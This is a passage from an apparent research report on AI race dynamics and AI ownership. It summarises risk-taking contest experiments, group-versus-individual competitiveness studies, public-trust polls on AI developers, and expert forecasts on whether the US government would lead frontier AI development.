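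| Maximum risk | Points each, if both always choose Safe | Points each, if both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, players earned far more points when both were cautious than when both rushed, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Unsafe was tempting because choosing it just once could be enough to win. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize with less than a 7% risk of a setback, and could expect about 103 points.

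Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. The 60% and 90% groups differed by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

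The strongest pattern was that players copied their rivals. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 2.4 times as high, so a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 70% of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with the player who was ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the findings as cause and effect.

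Nobody in the experiment played a state or a coalition, so it provides no basis for ranking the three owners. The results do suggest that an owner's conduct depends a good deal on what its rival has just done, which fits the models in which firms watch each other and respond. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so the danger was more like a product that fails after launch and ruins the company that sold it than a catastrophe that harms others. People might take more care if their choices could hurt others, or less if others would suffer most of the harm.

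Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier contest experiments, which found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes more of the prize. An owner that expects whoever finishes first to gain a decisive strategic advantage is in a contest where the winner takes a large share of the prize.

### Groups compete harder than individuals

Firms, states and coalitions all make decisions in groups, and psychologists have found that groups choose differently from individuals. In a typical experiment, two people play a prisoner's dilemma, and two groups of three play the same game for the same rewards per person. Each group discusses its choice and may send someone to talk to the other group.

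Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined 130 such comparisons in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003). Groups were on average 0.77 standard deviations more competitive than individuals, so a typical pair of groups competed harder than about 78% of pairs of individuals. The researchers attribute the difference to fear, because people expect another group to be less trustworthy than another person, and to greed, because members of a group can encourage one another to put its own interests first. The difference was larger when the conflict of interest was sharper.

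An experiment in which each "company" is one person may therefore make a race look gentler than it would be. This applies to all three owners, since each is a group, and it is a reason to doubt that personal friendships between chief executives or presidents would prevent a race. The groups in these studies were usually made up of strangers who met for about an hour. A company's board or a government has lawyers, a reputation to protect and a long history with its rivals, any of which could make it more careful or more hostile.

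### Whom the public trusts

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, provide the usual baseline for public trust in AI's developers. They surveyed 2,387 Americans and matched them to a representative sample of 2,000 (Campus Technology, *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?*, 2019). Half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 49% had the same confidence in the US military. Technology companies ranked somewhat lower, with Facebook last. On managing AI in the public interest, 41% had confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government. The United Nations also ranked below the companies.

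Americans at the time therefore trusted one part of the security state much more than the government that commands it. They may have been thinking of the military's competence or general prestige, without having any view about AI.

AI researchers had a very different opinion. The 524 surveyed, who had all published at leading AI conferences, trusted international and scientific organizations most, most Western technology companies moderately, and national militaries and Chinese technology companies little. If researchers act on these views, a security state that took over a project could lose some of the staff it needed, while a coalition might recruit more easily.

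More recent polls used different questions, so they cannot show whether trust in the military has fallen. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 44% of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them as it wanted. Someone could trust the military to build AI and still want a supplier to set limits. The answers may also reflect sympathy for one side of the dispute, which was in the news.

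University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) finds that Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI does not divide Americans by party. A project run by university researchers might therefore start with narrower support than the 2019 figures suggest.

Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to attack using AI. This fear could lead voters to support an AI race, but in another Gallup survey, published in September 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer this way, and support for the rules might fall if a rival moved ahead.

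GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of many polls, finds that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people elsewhere, and that trust in companies and governments is often low to middling. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Of these polls, this one comes closest to comparing a coalition with single states. But the EU regulates AI without owning a leading model, and people might trust it less if it had one.

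Public trust in an AI's owner is also a poor predictor of how that owner would behave. The public cannot observe internal deployment or classified projects, so its opinion mostly reflects other things the owner has done. Polls are better at predicting what voters would tolerate, such as a costly delay or a government takeover.

### Who experts expect to be in charge

In 2025, 11 people took part in a three-hour workshop on whether the US government would run the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model. This is close to the test of ownership used here. The forecasts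 assume that the AI first appears in the US, by the end of 2035:

| Who runs the project | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| A private company, without government leadership | 66% |
| Several laboratories that the government coordinates | 14% |
| One company under a voluntary government contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| A company's project that the government nationalizes partway | 4% |
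| One company that the government legally compels | 3% |

The second row describes a case where a single government would be in charge, which is not a coalition in the sense used here. The workshop participants did not forecast the chance of a multinational project. They gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, so the overall chance of such control is about 16%.

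The participants thought the government would prefer to work with willing companies because it supports free markets and needs their staff. They therefore considered nationalization unlikely, though much of the public argument is about it. Fear of China was a main reason to expect a government project. A reason to doubt there would be one was that AI might advance so quickly, and with so few dramatic signs, that the government would act too late.

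Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave the participants data on 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78% of very expensive projects and 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of important AI developments. Giving every category equal weight produced a 59% chance of a government-led project. The participants' average was 34%, which suggests that they put more weight on AI's mostly private past.

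The forecasts are very uncertain. Policy experts gave an average of 40% and professional forecasters 28%, and on average participants considered anything from 11% to 61% plausible. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Forecasters on the site Metaculus at the time put the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI" at 13%, though that question defined the technology differently.

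The workshop took place before the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models. That order showed that the US government can control who uses a model without running its development, an arrangement that would have counted as private in the workshop. The forecast may therefore be right about who builds the AI but understate how often the state has final authority over its use.
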